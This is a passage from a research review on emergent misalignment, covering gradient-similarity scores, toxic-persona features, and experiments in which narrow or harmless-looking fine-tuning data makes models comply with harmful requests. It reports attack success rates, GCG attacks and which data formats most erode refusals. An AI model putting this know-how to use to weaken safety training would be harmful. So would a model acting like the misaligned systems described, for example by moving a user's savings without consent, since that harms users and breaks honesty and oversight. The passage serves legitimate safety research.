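The scores before fine-tuning matter more for the kernel account than the 0.865, which is the most striking figure. A developer who wants to know whether a data set is dangerous has only the starting model. A similarity that appears during fine-tuning also can't explain why the first training steps began to spread harm.

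In Qwen, the starting gradients favored insecure code only slightly. Smaller Qwen assistants gave similar results, from 0.507 with half a billion parameters to 0.590 with 14 billion. In Mistral, secure code had the higher score in 57% of comparisons. Taken at face value, Mistral's starting gradients implied that secure code would encourage the harmful answers more, but the opposite happened. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link between insecure code and harmful answers appears only once the model has become misaligned.

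With 6,000 examples on each side, the sampling error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.005, so the choice of code examples can't explain either result. The choice of harmful answers could matter more, because using Qwen's answers instead of Mistral's moved Mistral's starting AUC from 0.431 to 0.502.

### What the starting scores could have missed

Even a small average difference between examples can matter in fine-tuning, which adds up the effects of thousands of them. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, Qwen's AUC of 0.552 means that insecure examples score on average 0.18 standard deviations higher than secure ones. That gap is almost useless for judging one piece of code, but over 6,000 examples the scatter averages out and the gap remains, so Qwen's starting gradients could still have pushed it steadily toward harmful answers. Mistral's result looks worse by the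 same reasoning, because its average gap would be 0.25 standard deviations in the wrong direction.

Compression could also hide a moral feature. SimpleLoRIF keeps only one product per layer, which preserves the strongest pattern in that layer's gradient and discards the rest. Suppose topic contributes 0.7 to the similarity of two examples in some layer and consent contributes 0.2, along separate directions. The compressed gradients would keep the topic component and lose the consent component.

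Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks after testing on mathematics whether a problem's similarity to the training problems predicted that the model would start solving it after training. The method predicted this only moderately well (AUC 0.684), even though the training and test problems shared a subject, so a weak result between Python code and violent wishes is less surprising.

The target also included only harmful answers. Fine-tuning can make a harmful answer more likely while making a safe answer to the same question even more likely, so the difference between the two matters. Suppose an insecure example has a similarity of 0.30 to a harmful answer and 0.10 to a safe one, and a secure example has 0.32 and 0.30. The secure example scores higher on the harmful answer alone, but the insecure example shifts the balance toward harm far more, because its difference is 0.20 rather than 0.02.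 A target that subtracts the safe answer could therefore reverse Mistral's result.

Loss gradients also call for caution because they depend on every part of a reply that the model predicts poorly, including its format. Giordani measured the average log-probability that three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B give to existing replies. For the insecure code, it was −50 in the pretrained model, −105 in the assistant and −18 in the misaligned model. For an ordinary set of harmless code, it was −58, −91 and −39. The assistant thus gives low probability to harmless code replies too, perhaps because it has learned to surround code with explanations. If so, much of the early error comes from format, which secure and insecure replies share, and the single line with the flaw would contribute little to the total.

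Reddy and colleagues also used SimpleLoRIF with a small ordinary Qwen model to build SafeTulu, a filtered training set that made other models harder to attack, so the method can find some safety-related signal in a model that is not misaligned. The results in the table are therefore good evidence that a developer could not have used this low-compute score to detect the danger of the insecure code. They are much weaker evidence that the full kernel contained no sign of it.

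### Why the later scores may overstate the link

The misaligned models had been trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. Loss gradients are shorter on examples a model has already fitted, and SimpleLoRIF's similarity formula does not divide by gradient length, so the difference in length alone could separate the two groups.

Suppose that the loss gradients of all the code examples point in the same direction, but those of insecure code are a third as long as those of secure code. If secure code has a similarity of −0.3 to one set of harmful answers, insecure code has a similarity of −0.1 and ranks higher. If secure code has a similarity of 0.3 to another set, insecure code has a similarity of 0.1 and ranks lower. Neither ranking reflects any resemblance between insecure code and harm.

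This could partly explain why the misaligned Qwen model's AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.247 when Mistral's harmful answers replaced its own. If insecure code and harmful answers shared a general component of harm, changing which model wrote the answers should not have reversed the ranking. Mistral's result was much more stable, at 0.865 and 0.832, but good fit could also produce a stable ranking. Scoring insecure examples the model had never seen would help separate the two explanations.

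The rise in Mistral's AUC also does not show that its gradient features changed, because training changes the model's errors even if the kernel stays fixed. To find out whether the model left the kernel regime, a researcher would have to directly compare its gradient features before and after training.

### The same code for a different purpose

Giordani compared the original insecure examples with the teaching control, using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as the starting model. For 400 examples from each set, he calculated the loss gradient with respect to the about 26 million weights in the last attention layer's output projection matrix. He subtracted the average of all 800 gradients from each one and took the cosine between every pair. Gradients from the same set were often similar, while those from different sets were often perpendicular or opposite.

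Giordani interprets this as a sign that the two sets would push the model along different and perhaps opposing paths, and that the model takes in the intention behind a request. The separation is interesting because the replies are identical. The opposition, however, may come from subtracting the average. If two groups of equal size have the average gradients $m_1$ and $m_2$, subtracting the overall average leaves

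$$\frac{m_1-m_2}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{m_2-m_1}{2},$$

which point in exactly opposite directions whatever the original gradients were. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 0.8, so training on either would move the parameters in largely the same direction. After centering they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. Centered cosines can show that two groups differ, but they can't show that the groups would train a model in opposite directions.

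The difference between the groups could also come from wording. Giordani describes the requests as comparable in length and format, but in his examples, a request for a user profile form has 19 words in the insecure set and 52 in the teaching set. The longer version mentions a security scanner, asks for flaws and ends with a note that the code is for legitimate purposes. Another teaching request ends with the same note. The attention layer uses the request while processing the reply, so a repeated note could add the same component to many gradients in the teaching set. Giordani acknowledges in an appendix that structural differences between the sets could have produced the result.

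Even if wording played no part, a model with no sensitivity to right and wrong could still produce different gradients for the two sets, because it assigns their flawed lines different probabilities. Suppose it gives a flawed line a probability of 0.3 when the user has asked for flaws and 0.01 when the user has not. Its error on that line is then 0.7 with the request and 0.99 without it, so the unrequested flaw produces the larger gradient. This may partly explain why the two sets have such different effects, since a model that already adds flaws on request should change less when trained to do so.

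Giordani also made the comparison in the pretrained model, but he presents both results as images without summary numbers, so readers cannot tell how much of the separation comes from instruction and safety training. He also did not compare either set with harmful answers to other questions. That comparison would test the kernel account most directly, because the teaching control keeps the code fixed. To rule out wording as the explanation, the requests would need to be the same length and use the same security terms, with one user asking for flaws to show students and another asking for flaws to plant in a customer's program.

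### Has the model lost its safety training?

The 2026 benchmark paper *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the reason for such broad generalization from narrow data as contested. Giordani argues that training on insecure code erodes earlier alignment training and lets the pretrained model's behavior return. In his data, the misaligned model's log-probability for a set of toxic replies is −165, close to the pretrained model's −171 and far from the assistant's −235.

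But the same thing happens with harmless replies. For true answers to factual questions, the values are −34, −43 and −77 in the same order. Giordani notes no clear difference between the harmful and harmless sets. Training on insecure code seems to have undone some of the assistant's general habits, but these figures do not show that it undid safety training in particular.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers in a few narrow areas, with an overall misalignment score of 7%. After supervised fine-tuning on incorrect advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the safety-trained version did. Because the model had little safety training to lose, the loss of safety training can't fully explain emergent misalignment.

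Scores on individual questions also suggest that the misaligned model did not simply return to its pretrained behavior. Zhang and colleagues scored answers from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on a scale where 100 means harmless. When the user said they had had enough of their husband, the pretrained model averaged 68, the assistant 99 and the misaligned model 94. When the user said they were bored, the averages were 97, 100 and 83. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the model was therefore much less harmful than the pretrained model on the husband question but more harmful on the boredom question. The comparison is imperfect because Zhang and colleagues formatted the questions differently for the pretrained model.

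### Why a general lesson can be easier to learn

According to the summary by Reddy and colleagues, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) find that models trained on different kinds of narrow bad data develop a shared internal representation of general misalignment. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, they argue that general misalignment is a more stable solution, and reaches a lower loss, than misalignment confined to the training task.

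The kernel account can produce such a preference. Suppose each insecure example has a gradient feature with a component of length $a$ along a direction for harmful behavior in general and a component of length $b$ along a separate direction for insecure code. The shortest parameter change that fits the example obtains a share

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2}$$

of the required change in output through the general direction. With $a=2$ and $b=1$, the share is 80%. The model could fit the data through insecure code alone, but that would take a parameter change more than twice as long. Gradient descent from the starting model would choose the shorter one.

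Zhang and colleagues found indirect support when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a model that fitted the training data equally well and was clearly better aligned elsewhere; the largest advantage on 320 harmful questions was about two points out of 100. This shows that a narrow solution is hard to find by accident, but one may still exist, because every run trained the model toward the same replies.

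This explanation is hard to reconcile with the scores before fine-tuning. If insecure code and harmful answers already shared a strong general direction, insecure code should have scored clearly higher in both starting models. Either SimpleLoRIF failed to detect that direction, or the direction became strong only as training changed the gradient features. In the second case, the general solution could be easy to reach even though the starting kernel barely reflected it.

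### Characters as a basis for similarity

Wang and colleagues explain the spread of misalignment through personas, characters with consistent traits that a model learns from its training text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice or insecure code, they looked for the components whose activity had increased most. They then strengthened or weakened 1,000 of these by adding a fixed vector to the activations.

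The component that most strongly controlled misalignment is usually active when a morally questionable character speaks in pretraining text. Strengthening this "toxic persona" made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues propose that training on bad replies amplifies the persona because such a character would plausibly write them. Misalignment then spreads to topics such as wishes, money and power because the persona has opinions about those too.

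Similar evidence comes from other components and other models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" component that becomes less active in misaligned models. Strengthening it brings their misalignment score below 1%. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* and found similar features. Among a million web documents, those that best matched the features often told stories of villains and domination.

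Personas could explain the result of the teaching control. A helpful teacher might write flawed code for a student who asked for it, but a saboteur would hide the flaw from a customer. Consent would then matter as evidence about the writer. Grouping examples by the character who would write them differs from grouping them by topic, but is less precise than grouping them by consent. Several of the ten components that Wang and colleagues identified concern sarcasm, satire or fiction, which are closer to style than to any moral feature.

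Retraining also suggests that the grouping is broad. About 120 examples of secure code brought the misaligned GPT-4o's score almost to zero, and correct health advice had nearly the same effect, even though it contains no lesson about computer security. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. If the father's assistant had become generally malicious, correct medical answers might restore its good behavior in general without teaching it to ask before moving money.

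These results concern activations, so they don't show whether the starting model's gradients on insecure code already point toward the toxic persona. A researcher could test this by calculating the inner product between the gradient of the persona's activity on unrelated questions and the loss gradients of the insecure examples. This would predict whether the first training step strengthens the persona, and it wouldn't depend on the wording of any particular harmful answer.

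In *Understanding emergent misalignment via feature superposition geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. If the directions for insecure code and harmful advice have a cosine of 0.3, strengthening one by 1 unit also strengthens the other by 0.3. Zhang and colleagues report that Minegishi and colleagues found a similarity between the training data and a harmful direction. Such overlap could come from shared meaning or from the model lacking room to keep unrelated features apart.

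### Predicting which answers will become harmful

The activation result from Zhang and colleagues is better evidence than the gradient studies that the starting model contains useful information about how misalignment will spread. They took Qwen assistants' activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning and measured their squared projections onto 150 random directions. A regression on these values predicted how harmless the answer to each question would be after fine-tuning. It explained between 22% and 52% of the variance on held-out questions. With activations from the purely pretrained models, it explained between 27% and 48%, so the prediction doesn't depend on instruction or safety training.

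However, the regression was trained on scores obtained after fine-tuning, so it is a labelled readout like the classifiers described earlier. It also may not reflect any effect of the training data. Questions about crime might score lower than questions about cooking in almost any model, and the regression could predict that difference from topic alone, which is easy to read from activations. A stricter test would predict the change in each score after fine-tuning, controlling for the starting model's score and the question's topic.

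Another result from Zhang and colleagues is closer to the kernel account. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much each test question's activations overlapped with those of the training requests. They then measured how closely the test question's internal change matched the changes on the training requests. At layer 32 of 64, using the last token of each question, the overlap explained about 84% of the variation in the match, compared with about 3% for random directions. They also report in a conference summary that the overlap could explain differences in alignment scores after fine-tuning.

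Similarity in the starting model can therefore predict which questions will undergo similar internal changes, although the overlap might consist mostly of topic and format. Layer depth makes a large difference. At the last layer, 64, the overlap explained only about 26%. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona in GPT-4o's middle layer, and Giordani saw the misaligned Qwen model begin to diverge from the assistant around layer 30. SimpleLoRIF used only the last four blocks, so its weak starting scores may come partly from looking in the wrong part of the network.

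## Retraining tests on harmless-looking data

Gradient similarity is useful for safety only if it predicts how training changes a model. Researchers can test this by ranking the examples in an ordinary data set by how closely their loss gradients match those of harmful answers. They then retrain one copy of a safety-trained model on the top-ranked examples and another on the bottom-ranked ones. If gradient similarity predicts the effects of training, the copy trained on the top-ranked examples should comply with more harmful requests than the other. Sorting requests into classes, as the detectors did, is a weaker test because it doesn't measure those effects.

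He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, ran the retraining test on Llama-2-7b-chat. They took examples from Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers, after using keywords to filter out harmful entries and refusals. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complied with, which was 0% on their 520 requests before retraining. Retraining on 100 random examples raised it to an average of 13.0% for Alpaca and 8.2% for Dolly. Since even random harmless examples raise the rate, the test is whether the ranking predicts how much different examples raise it.

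### Harmful answers as the only reference

The reference set was ten requests about illegal activities, each with a harmful answer. The one-sided score is an example's similarity to the average gradient of the harmful answers. He et al. also tried a two-sided score, which subtracts from the one-sided score the example's similarity to the average gradient of safe answers to the same requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent after retraining on 100 examples, averaged over five runs.

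| Data | Score | Top 100 | Bottom 100 | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | One-sided | 46.6 | 53.1 | 13.0 |
| Alpaca | Two-sided | 66.5 | 3.8 | 13.0 |
| Dolly | One-sided | 4.9 | 47.9 | 8.2 |
| Dolly | Two-sided | 53.3 | 17.5 | 8.2 |

With the one-sided score, training on examples from either end of the Alpaca ranking did about four times as much damage as training on random examples, and the difference between the two ends was within run-to-run variation. On Dolly, the order was the reverse of what was expected, and the gap was too large to be noise. He and colleagues suspect that the score misses some confounding factor, but they do not identify one. Subtracting the similarity to safe answers restored the expected order in both data sets.

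The one-sided score's failure is visible only at the bottom of the ranking. Retraining on just the top 100 Alpaca examples would have made the score look successful, at 46.6% against 13.0% for random examples.

### Why the subtraction helps

Let $x$ be a harmful request, $y^h$ a harmful answer to it and $y^s$ a safe one. The loss on an answer is minus its log-probability, so the difference between the two loss gradients is

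$$\nabla\ell(x,y^h)-\nabla\ell(x,y^s)=-\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi(y^h\mid x)}{\pi(y^s\mid x)}.$$

One small training step on an example $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z)$. It therefore changes the log-odds of the harmful answer over the safe one by

$$\eta\,\big\langle\nabla\ell(z),\;\nabla\ell(x,y^h)-\nabla\ell(x,y^s)\big\rangle,$$

which is the learning rate times the two-sided score. As in the case of insecure code, a harmful answer can become more likely while the safe answer gains even more, so the kernel account itself favors the two-sided score. The failure of the one-sided ranking is not evidence against that account.

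The subtraction also cancels much of the topic's effect on the gradients, because both answers follow the same request. This works like a contrast pair, except that the request stays the same and the answer varies. For the first token, the model's current prediction cancels too, so harmful requests no longer look alike merely because the assistant refuses them. The cancellation is incomplete for later tokens, because the two answers have created different contexts. He et al. also scale all gradients to the same length, so their score only approximates the formula.

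A one-sided ranking can also place damaging examples near the bottom. For example, a list of party games might have a similarity of −0.10 to the harmful answers and −0.30 to the refusals. Its one-sided score is low but its two-sided score is 0.20, so training on it makes the model more likely to comply.

Something like this seems to have happened with the random examples. He et al. report that random selections had an average cosine of −0.04 with the harmful data. That alone implies that harmful answers should become less likely, yet attack success rose from 0% to 13%. This could have happened if refusals lost even more probability than harmful answers did.

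### Repetitions on newer models

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-sided ranking on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained adapters on 1,000 examples at a time and tested them with three sets of harmful requests. In all 18 combinations of model, data set and test, training on the top-ranked examples did more damage than training on the bottom-ranked ones. This is good evidence that the ranking reflects real differences in how much damage the examples do.

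With Dolly, however, training on the bottom of the ranking did more damage than training on random examples in all nine comparisons. On one test of direct harmful requests, Llama 3.1 reached 75.8% after training on the top of the Dolly ranking, 31.5% after training on the bottom and 21.5% after training on random examples. He and colleagues had found the same pattern for Dolly on a smaller scale. Perhaps examples at either extreme are unusual in some way that disrupts refusals.

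The top of the ranking is also less reliable in some settings. For Llama 3.1 and Alpaca on the same test, *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 11.0% for the top 1,000 examples and 22.5% for random ones, while the DataShield experiments found 28.5% and 26.3%. The top examples were therefore less harmful than random ones in the first comparison and about as harmful in the second.

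Two-sided references also help when examples are ranked by activations instead of gradients. Li and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by their internal activations in Llama 3. When they left out the safe reference answers, the top of the ranking became less harmful and the bottom considerably more harmful. In the 2024 paper, He and colleagues concluded that gradients are more stable than activations, partly because an activation ranking of school mathematics problems put the safer ones on top (18.3% against 47.3% at the bottom). But their activation method used only harmful answers, whereas their gradient method used both kinds, so the lack of safe answers may explain why the activation ranking failed.

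The one-sided ranking from *GradSafe* also fails. Zhang and colleagues ranked the Alpaca examples for Llama 3.1 by its measure of similarity to unsafe prompts. Retraining on the top 1,000 examples produced an attack success rate of 9.0%, compared with 43.0% for the bottom 1,000.

### Filtering a full training set

A newer result seems to contradict this. Reddy and colleagues used a one-sided score to filter Tulu 3, a public training set of 939,343 examples, and their filter did better than a two-sided one. They scored each example by comparing its compressed SimpleLoRIF gradient, calculated in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from the SafeRLHF data set. They then removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores to produce SafeTulu.

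They then trained several models on each version of the data and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs. The content judge was a language model that scored how unsafe each example looked.

| Training data | Qwen 1.7B | Llama 1B | Olmo 1B | Llama 8B |
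|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| 20% removed by content judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% removed by two-sided score | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| 20% removed by one-sided score | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

The one-sided filter did best in every column. Standard errors were mostly between 0.3 and 2.6 points, so the gains for the three smaller models are clear. The gain for the larger Llama is less certain, since removing examples at random also lowered its rate by 2 points. SafeTulu also had the lowest rates under a second attack, which leads a model toward a harmful request through a series of innocent-looking questions, though the reductions were only 3 to 7 points. Scores from one small Qwen model also helped models from other families, so at least part of what the scores measure isn't specific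 to that model.

The conflict with the 2024 result is smaller than it looks. Removing the highest-scoring examples tests only the top of the ranking, and on Alpaca the top of the one-sided ranking was much more harmful than random data. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% instead would expose the old problem. If that also made models safer, the one-sided score would be placing unusual examples at both ends of the ranking. Reddy and colleagues do not report this experiment. The Dolly result is harder to reconcile, because its top examples did less damage than random ones, so removing them would presumably not have helped.

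The two filters differ in more than the subtraction. The two-sided method of He and colleagues scores the first ten tokens of a response, which usually show whether the model is refusing, while SimpleLoRIF scores the whole response. The two-sided method also compares each example with one average over all the harmful answers, whereas Reddy and colleagues group the harmful answers into clusters and compare each example with the nearest cluster. He and colleagues had used only ten answers from one category, but an average over tens of thousands of varied answers could blur most of what makes any of them harmful. Any of these differences could explain why the two-sided filter did poorly.

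The training was different too. He et al. started with a model that refused every harmful request and measured how much of that refusal it lost. Tulu 3 includes examples that teach refusal, so a filter can help by removing damaging examples and hurt by removing protective ones. To test whether the subtraction helps at this scale, a researcher would have to keep the tokens, clusters and reference requests the same and change only whether the score includes the safe answers.

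### What the filter removed

Most of the removed examples look harmless. In a subset of mathematics problems solved with computer code, the filter was 1.7 times as likely as usual to remove an example whose code had failed and produced an error trace. It also tended to remove simple requests for a Python function and word problems with plain arithmetic, and to keep problems with explicit algebra or calculus. In two multilingual subsets, it removed English text more often than text in other languages.

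Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply without hesitation, but they call these patterns "suggestive rather than established". Some of the patterns are weak. The filter removed only 7.9% of the subset with error traces, and so about 13% of the examples that contained one, which is less than the 20% it removed from Tulu 3 as a whole. The preference for English could be a matter of style, because English examples should resemble English reference answers more closely whatever their topic. Reddy and colleagues offer a different explanation, that Tulu 3's data is unusually clean.

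The filter also removed 39% and 41% of two subsets made for safety training, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, about twice the overall rate. One removed example was a plain refusal to help share illegal pornography. The filter kept another example that refused to help organize a dogfight but then suggested legal activities with dogs. These removals are what one would expect if the score partly follows topic, though Reddy and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. A refusal about pornography is about much the same subject as a harmful answer, and a one-sided score has no safe answer to subtract. The refusal could also have scored higher because it was short, and the removal rates do not show how many of the removed safety examples were refusals.

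Such a filter may become less effective if it removes so much data that it also discards protective examples. For the smallest Llama model, attack success fell steadily from 38.0% to 30.3% as the share of removed data rose to 20%, but it was back up to 39.0% when 40% was removed. Reddy and colleagues saw the same reversal for the content judge at a smaller share, and suggest that the judge had begun to discard data that supports safety.

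### Damage from the least similar examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, question how much the choice of examples matters. They fine-tuned the standard Llama 3.1 8B assistant and two versions with extra safety training on 100 Alpaca examples, chosen either at random or because their gradients were least similar to a harmful reference. Even the least similar examples raised attack success to 52.7–54.6%, while random examples raised it to 63.4–83.0%.

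Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict between gradients affects how bad the damage is but isn't needed for it. They report that the top examples do comparable damage but give no figure for them. The result is a fair objection to filtering as a complete defense. It is a weaker objection to gradient similarity, because their description mentions only a harmful reference, which would make their ranking one-sided. The bottom of He and colleagues' one-sided Alpaca ranking produced 53.1%, so a similar figure from another one-sided ranking is unsurprising. A two-sided ranking might have found safer examples.

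Even a perfect ranking would not guarantee that the lowest-ranked examples are harmless, because a ranking only compares examples with each other. Every Alpaca answer is a helpful reply to a request, so all of them, including the lowest-ranked, might raise the odds of complying at least a little.

The fine-tuning also disrupted much more than refusals. Training all the parameters on 100 random examples lowered the standard assistant's score on the knowledge test MMLU from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the model may have left the kernel regime. With LoRA, attack success after the same number of examples was only 2.4%. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* had found a similar contrast between full fine-tuning and LoRA.

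Guo and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning on 100 examples, the gradients on refusals varied about eleven times as strongly along their main direction in one part of the last layer. But these are loss gradients, so larger errors on refusals could explain part or all of the increase even if the gradient features stayed fixed, as they do in the kernel regime.

### Readiness to comply

One explanation for these results is that gradient similarity tracks how readily an example teaches the model to comply with any request. The two-sided score fits this explanation closely, because it estimates the change in the odds that the model answers a harmful request rather than refusing it.

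The DataShield experiments provide some direct support. Zhang and colleagues defined one direction in Llama 3's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and a second that separates harmful answers from refusals. After harmless fine-tuning, the activations on harmful requests had moved a lot along the second direction and very little along the first. So the model still clearly distinguished harmful from harmless requests but had become more willing to answer the harmful ones. Ranking Alpaca examples by how far each shifts activations along the second direction also worked better than ranking them by gradients. In Llama 3, fine-tuning on the top 1,000 examples led to 63.8% attack success on the test of direct requests and the bottom 1,000 to 1.5%, compared with 51.3% and 30.0% for the two-sided gradient ranking.

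Guo and colleagues reach a similar view, that fine-tuning leaves the model's information about harm in place but disrupts how that information leads to a refusal. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to 0%. In one of the models with extra safety training, starting the reply with "I'm sorry" lowered attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% without retraining.

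The recovery in refusals when a reply begins with an apology doesn't show that anything from safety training survived, because a model with no safety training also usually continues an apology with a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-2-7B after pretraining alone. The model gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests, but to between 2% and 16% when its reply began with a standard refusal phrase.

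Refusal rates on a test of harmless requests that look suspicious count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the SafeTulu filter merely made models less willing to comply. That should have raised the rates, but they hardly changed for Qwen (65.3% to 65.1%) and Olmo (49.5% to 51.1%), and fell slightly for both Llama models. The rates vary by several points between runs, so the test could have missed a small increase.

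### Format

The other explanation is that the similarity follows the form of the answer. Of the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' gradient method ranked highest, 45 asked for a list. In Dolly, about half of the top answers began as lists. When harmful answers from the hate speech category were the reference, 32 of the top Alpaca examples were mathematics or unit conversions. The selected examples included requests to name five American presidents and to add 2 and 6.

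He and colleagues then tested format separately. Retraining on a hundred randomly chosen Alpaca examples with lists raised attack success to 39.4%, and a hundred with mathematics raised it to 56.3%. When they rewrote the answers in random examples as lists, the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The questions stayed the same and the content of the answers largely did too, so this is strong evidence that format alone can cause most of the damage. The subtraction in the two-sided score would not remove this effect, because harmful answers often give numbered steps while refusals are usually apologetic prose. The difference between their gradients therefore includes the difference in format.

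But format can't be the whole explanation. He et al. also ranked GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with similarly formatted answers. Retraining on the top 100 led to 53.4% attack success, compared with 19.4% for the bottom 100, while the model's accuracy on such problems was similar afterwards (21.0% and 19.2%). Researchers also disagree about which format is dangerous. Zhang et al. found that the riskiest examples were open-ended questions with longer answers, whereas the filter used by Reddy et al. favored direct and often shorter answers. The methods, models and data sets differ, but a single harmful format should have appeared more consistently.

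### Where the two explanations meet

Format and compliance are hard to separate because safety-trained models refuse in their first few words. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96% of harmful requests, and that fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the probabilities of the first few tokens the most. An answer that starts with "1." is a list, but it also doesn't start with a refusal. He and colleagues similarly suggest that their selected examples may shift the model's openings from an apology to a first step.

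Retraining on refusals written as numbered lists could help to show whether format or readiness to comply better explains why harmless-looking data makes a model comply with harmful requests. If these refusals had the same effect, format would be the better explanation. If they did not, but direct answers in plain prose did, readiness to comply would be the better explanation.

Neither property distinguishes cases by consent or stakes. If the father's assistant learned to answer directly by training on lists of party games, it would become more likely to move his savings whether he had agreed or knew nothing about it. The retraining tests could not detect whether the increase differed between these cases, because they measure compliance only with requests the assistant should always refuse.

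## Retraining tests on harmful advice

Ordinary instructions differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which property makes some of them damaging. Using only training examples that give bad advice on the same subject removes much of that variation. Researchers can then rank the examples by influence score, confirm the ranking by retraining, and look for what the highest-ranked examples have in common. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at the research group EleutherAI did this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. Their study comes closest to examining which properties of a harmful example affect its gradient.

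### Scoring each piece of advice

The tests used three of the wrong-advice datasets made by Wang and colleagues, on cars, careers and education. Each has 6,000 examples, 5,900 of them used for training. The main model was OLMo 3 7B, already trained to follow instructions. After one pass of fine-tuning on a dataset with a LoRA adapter, it answered 44 questions, mostly on other subjects, ten times each. Qwen 3 32B rated every answer from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, Qwen rated more than 95% of OLMo's answers as aligned.

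Paulo and colleagues then used the misaligned model's own answers as the target for the influence scores. Let $s_{ij}$ be the rating of answer $y_{ij}$ to question $x_i$, and $\bar s_i$ the average rating for that question. Leaving aside details of the loss, the target gradient is

$$g=\sum_{i,j}(\bar s_i-s_{ij})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_{ij}\mid x_i).$$

If a question has two answers rated 1 and 9, their weights are 4 and −4, so the sum is a two-sided score of the kind that worked best on Alpaca and Dolly. A training example is influential if a step on it would move the parameters along $g$. One version of the score is the cosine between gradients, and the other adds EK-FAC, an approximation to the inverse Hessian.

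The gradients come from the fine-tuned model, so the scores don't describe the kernel before fine-tuning. But the model had trained on every example exactly once, which avoids the main problem with the insecure-code scores, which came from a model trained on only one of the two groups.

### Removing a fifth of the advice

Each retraining result is an average over 12 runs, with four random initializations and three orderings of the data. A model trained on all the bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, and removing a random fifth of the data hardly changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Cosine similarity did nearly as well as EK-FAC, and the order was the same for advice about cars and education.

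WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and responses, labels all this advice unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by its underlying probabilities. Removing the 20% it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the 20% it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. Rankings by length or training loss predicted little or nothing. The length result rules out one simple stylistic explanation, and the loss result makes it unlikely that the scores just pick out examples the model still gets wrong.

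The ranking also predicted misalignment between the extremes. Among models trained on separate tenths of the data, misalignment fell fairly steadily from the most to the least influential tenth. The most influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential a rate about 20 points lower. Training on only the least influential 5% still gave a misalignment rate of about 20%, compared with up to 60% for the top 5%.

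On a mixture of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard told the two kinds apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of the data that EK-FAC ranked highest left the model slightly better aligned than removing WildGuard's highest-ranked fifth, even though WildGuard's fifth contained more bad advice. So the gradients contain information about the effects of training that a very good harm classifier lacks.

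Some of that information may be about how effectively an example trains a model to give bad career advice in particular. A model trained on only the least influential fifth of the examples gave bad career advice a little under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of them. The examples that spread less misalignment to other questions were therefore also less effective at producing bad career advice.

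### Wrongness, harm and vulnerability

Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each example for wrongness, harm potential, user vulnerability, subtlety and confidence, to find out what the influential examples have in common. Influence correlated only with wrongness and overconfidence, and only moderately. Choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing hypothesis about which characteristic drives the effect.

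The ten highest- and ten lowest-ranked career examples suggest what the two correlations reflect. Near the top, a paralegal asks whether to learn the programming language Go, and the reply claims it is only used for games and recommends a certificate in typewriting. Near the bottom, a business analyst asks for a rigorous course in risk analysis, and the reply recommends a beginners' class in Excel. Another low-ranked reply tells someone moving into sales to practice pitches on friends, which is hardly bad advice. The correlation with wrongness may therefore come partly from examples that were meant to give wrong advice but didn't.

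That would also help explain an apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, who had GPT-4o write separate sets of obviously and subtly incorrect answers. Training on the subtle ones caused slightly more misalignment. A subtly incorrect answer can still be thoroughly wrong, whereas many of the low-ranked replies here are merely unhelpful.

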